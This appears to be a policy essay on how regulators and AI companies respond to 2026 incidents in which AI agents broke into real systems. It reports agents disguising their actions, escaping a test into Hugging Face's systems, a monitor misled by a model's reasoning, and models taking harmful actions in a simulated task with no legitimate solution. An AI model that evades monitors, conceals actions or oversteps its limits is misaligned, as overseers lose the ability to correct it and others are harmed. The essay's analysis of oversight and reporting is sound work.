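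The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. But it counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face attack began inside a test. Tom's Hardware noted in July that an identical event would not appear to trigger the new power. The bill also applies to companies that sell access to such systems, while the model behind most of the attack was for internal use only.

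This bill covers many accidents but probably not the one its sponsors cite, which is the opposite of overfitting to the last accident. Its exemption for tests has a sensible purpose, since testers provoke bad behaviour deliberately and would do so less if every result counted as an incident. Congress could keep most of that benefit by exempting a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment.

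### What a rule fitted to the break-ins would miss

A standard that required sealed sandboxes, solvable tasks and live monitoring of every cyber test would probably have prevented most of the 2026 incidents, but it would do little about several other dangers.

Biological weapons are the clearest example, because a person can ask a chatbot for help without any agent escaping. Anthropic uses automatic filters to block such requests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not cover conversations with the company's contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. It is still conjecture that a model's help will lead to an attack. According to The Next Web, most coverage of the report that disclosed the lapse led instead with Anthropic's higher estimate of the risk from misaligned models. The availability heuristic would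 predict that emphasis, since the coverage came a month after the Hugging Face attack.

Researchers have documented small-scale deception by AI agents. METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the records it evaluated. Monitoring may also miss attacks. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed the attack in the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the situation as one where nothing real was at stake. Nobody has shown a model carrying out a long-term plan to mislead its developer, and Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal what it had done.

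Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), measured how persuasive 19 models were in experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. They found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Any effect on a real election is conjecture. A standard for agent tests would not cover such persuasion, because a persuasive chatbot does exactly what its user asks.

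Companies already use AI models in their own research. The fear is that models will help build their successors faster than people can check them, though this is still a forecast. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit requirements for such research. If she succeeds, Congress will have a bill that addresses this danger before it has caused an accident.

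Slow harms, such as a growing dependence on chatbots, may never produce an accident to investigate, and bills with high damage thresholds don't cover them. A draft bill that Anthropic has shared with Congress would let the government block a model only if it could foreseeably cause over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, in the near future. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. These conditions would exclude a chatbot that gradually harmed thousands of users.

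### New risks from the response

One possible side effect is less testing by outsiders. Anthropic's outside cyber tests were paused but have resumed, and a lasting decline is conjecture. A decline would do harm, because outsiders find things that developers miss. Anthropic has said that work by American and British government testers "materially improved the security of our systems". Small research groups may also find it hard to meet the new conditions, which require a hardened sandbox and continuous monitoring.

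Companies may also become less willing to disclose incidents. METR's investigators wrote that they were aware their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Nobody has documented a company hiding an incident because of this pressure. In July, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, which is some evidence in the other direction.

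Making a company pay for attacks by its agents gives it more reason to prevent them, but could also discourage it from searching 481 million old records for attacks that nobody else has noticed. A law could reduce this problem by lowering the penalty for companies that come forward. The Kill Switch Act would make voluntary disclosure a factor in setting fines.

If training penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving, the model may learn to avoid detection and keep misbehaving. Anthropic changed the monitor it uses in training for this reason. The risk is plausible, but none of the 2026 incidents has been traced to it.

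### Reporting incidents and near misses

California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Most of the definition requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. The Hugging Face attack might qualify, because the agents disguised some of their actions and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. Anthropic's four incidents probably would not, because nobody was hurt and Claude hid nothing. An AI model can thus enter a real company's systems without its developer clearly having to report it.

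The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. Public databases collect AI failures, but they rely heavily on press reports, so they contain few near misses from inside companies. The agents' messages in May and the crash on 4 July were the kind of event that aviation's voluntary reporting system exists to collect. An AI version would be harder to run. NASA can protect an airline pilot by removing names, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so the details of an incident might identify the company even without names.

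Independent investigation is also missing. In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022), Carl Macrae studied the NTSB's investigation of a 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, but the investigators also examined the car's software, Uber's management and the weak oversight of such tests. Macrae argues that AI failures need this kind of inquiry because their causes extend well beyond the technology.

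METR's work at OpenAI was a useful start but limited. OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, and the investigation did not cover the company's own handling of the incident. There were also so many records that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Anthropic has since given METR broader access for an initial eight weeks and lets its employees share confidential information. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to assess whether a developer's planned fixes would address the root causes. But METR still needs an invitation, whereas the NTSB can investigate a plane crash without the airline's consent.

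### Standards without an accident history

Companies, experts and other interested groups agree on consensus standards, such as NFPA's fire codes, in committees. These committees usually draw on records of past accidents, and AI has few. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, informs the company's approach. Organisations that follow ISO 42001 assess their risks and review their controls. The standard does not specify how strong a sandbox must be, so it is unlikely to overfit to past accidents, but an organisation could follow it and still have a weak sandbox.

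Safety cases, like those for North Sea platforms, could supply more of the detail. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies the idea to the decision to deploy a frontier system. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the July attack, so a safety case written only before release would have missed it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers justify training a system as well as releasing it. OpenAI has called for a safety case before each frontier training run, which would provide the justification for training.

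Writing a safety case at the right time would not by itself make its argument sound. OpenAI had tested and approved its sandbox before the attack, so a safety case written in June could have cited those tests as evidence. The observations from late May contradicted the tests but had not reached the people who would later handle the crash. An AI safety case could fail as the Nimrod's did unless an independent reviewer can question staff and see such observations.

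Committees can also turn incidents into tests. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, with a task that had no legitimate solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. A standard could cap the rate of such actions in a test like this. Developers might then train their models to pass the test, so an independent body would need to keep some versions secret and change them often. The results are also uncertain, because the newer models took the harmful action only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

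### Whether standards will fixate on the first visible failure

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has said that the head of a leading AI company told him governments would regulate only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. This is one unnamed executive's opinion, reported second-hand. If the executive is right, legislators will write the main AI rules soon after a single vivid accident and with little time to act, which are the conditions that produce overfitting. In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that AI regulation concentrates on familiar, immediate harms and neglects rare, catastrophic ones, which it should prepare for before any has happened.

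Companies have already moved some way in this direction. Most of the safeguards they added in the summer concern sandboxes, monitoring and cyber tests. Anthropic says it had not anticipated these specific incidents in its pre-release testing, which now covers them, and that other gaps probably remain.

The opposite view is that small, early incidents give regulators evidence before mistakes do serious harm. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, and it revealed the part played by impossible tasks, ignored warnings and missing monitors. Most of these lessons apply to more than one kind of attack. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned that future incidents may look different. Public concern may also be enough to produce laws without a catastrophe. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and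 data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

So far the legislation fits the second view better. The main bills before Congress cover audits, weapons and catastrophic risk in general, and some of their text was written before the break-ins. But none has passed, and Congress could still narrow them to the incidents members remember best. Companies are more likely to fixate on the last break-in when they write their own technical standards, because engineers start by closing the hole an agent has just used.

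Learning from small incidents also depends on the next failure being small. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one. That is her judgement, and nobody has the data to test it. Aviation regulators could study thousands of near misses between crashes, whereas AI regulators have learned of only a few incidents, mostly because the companies chose to disclose them.
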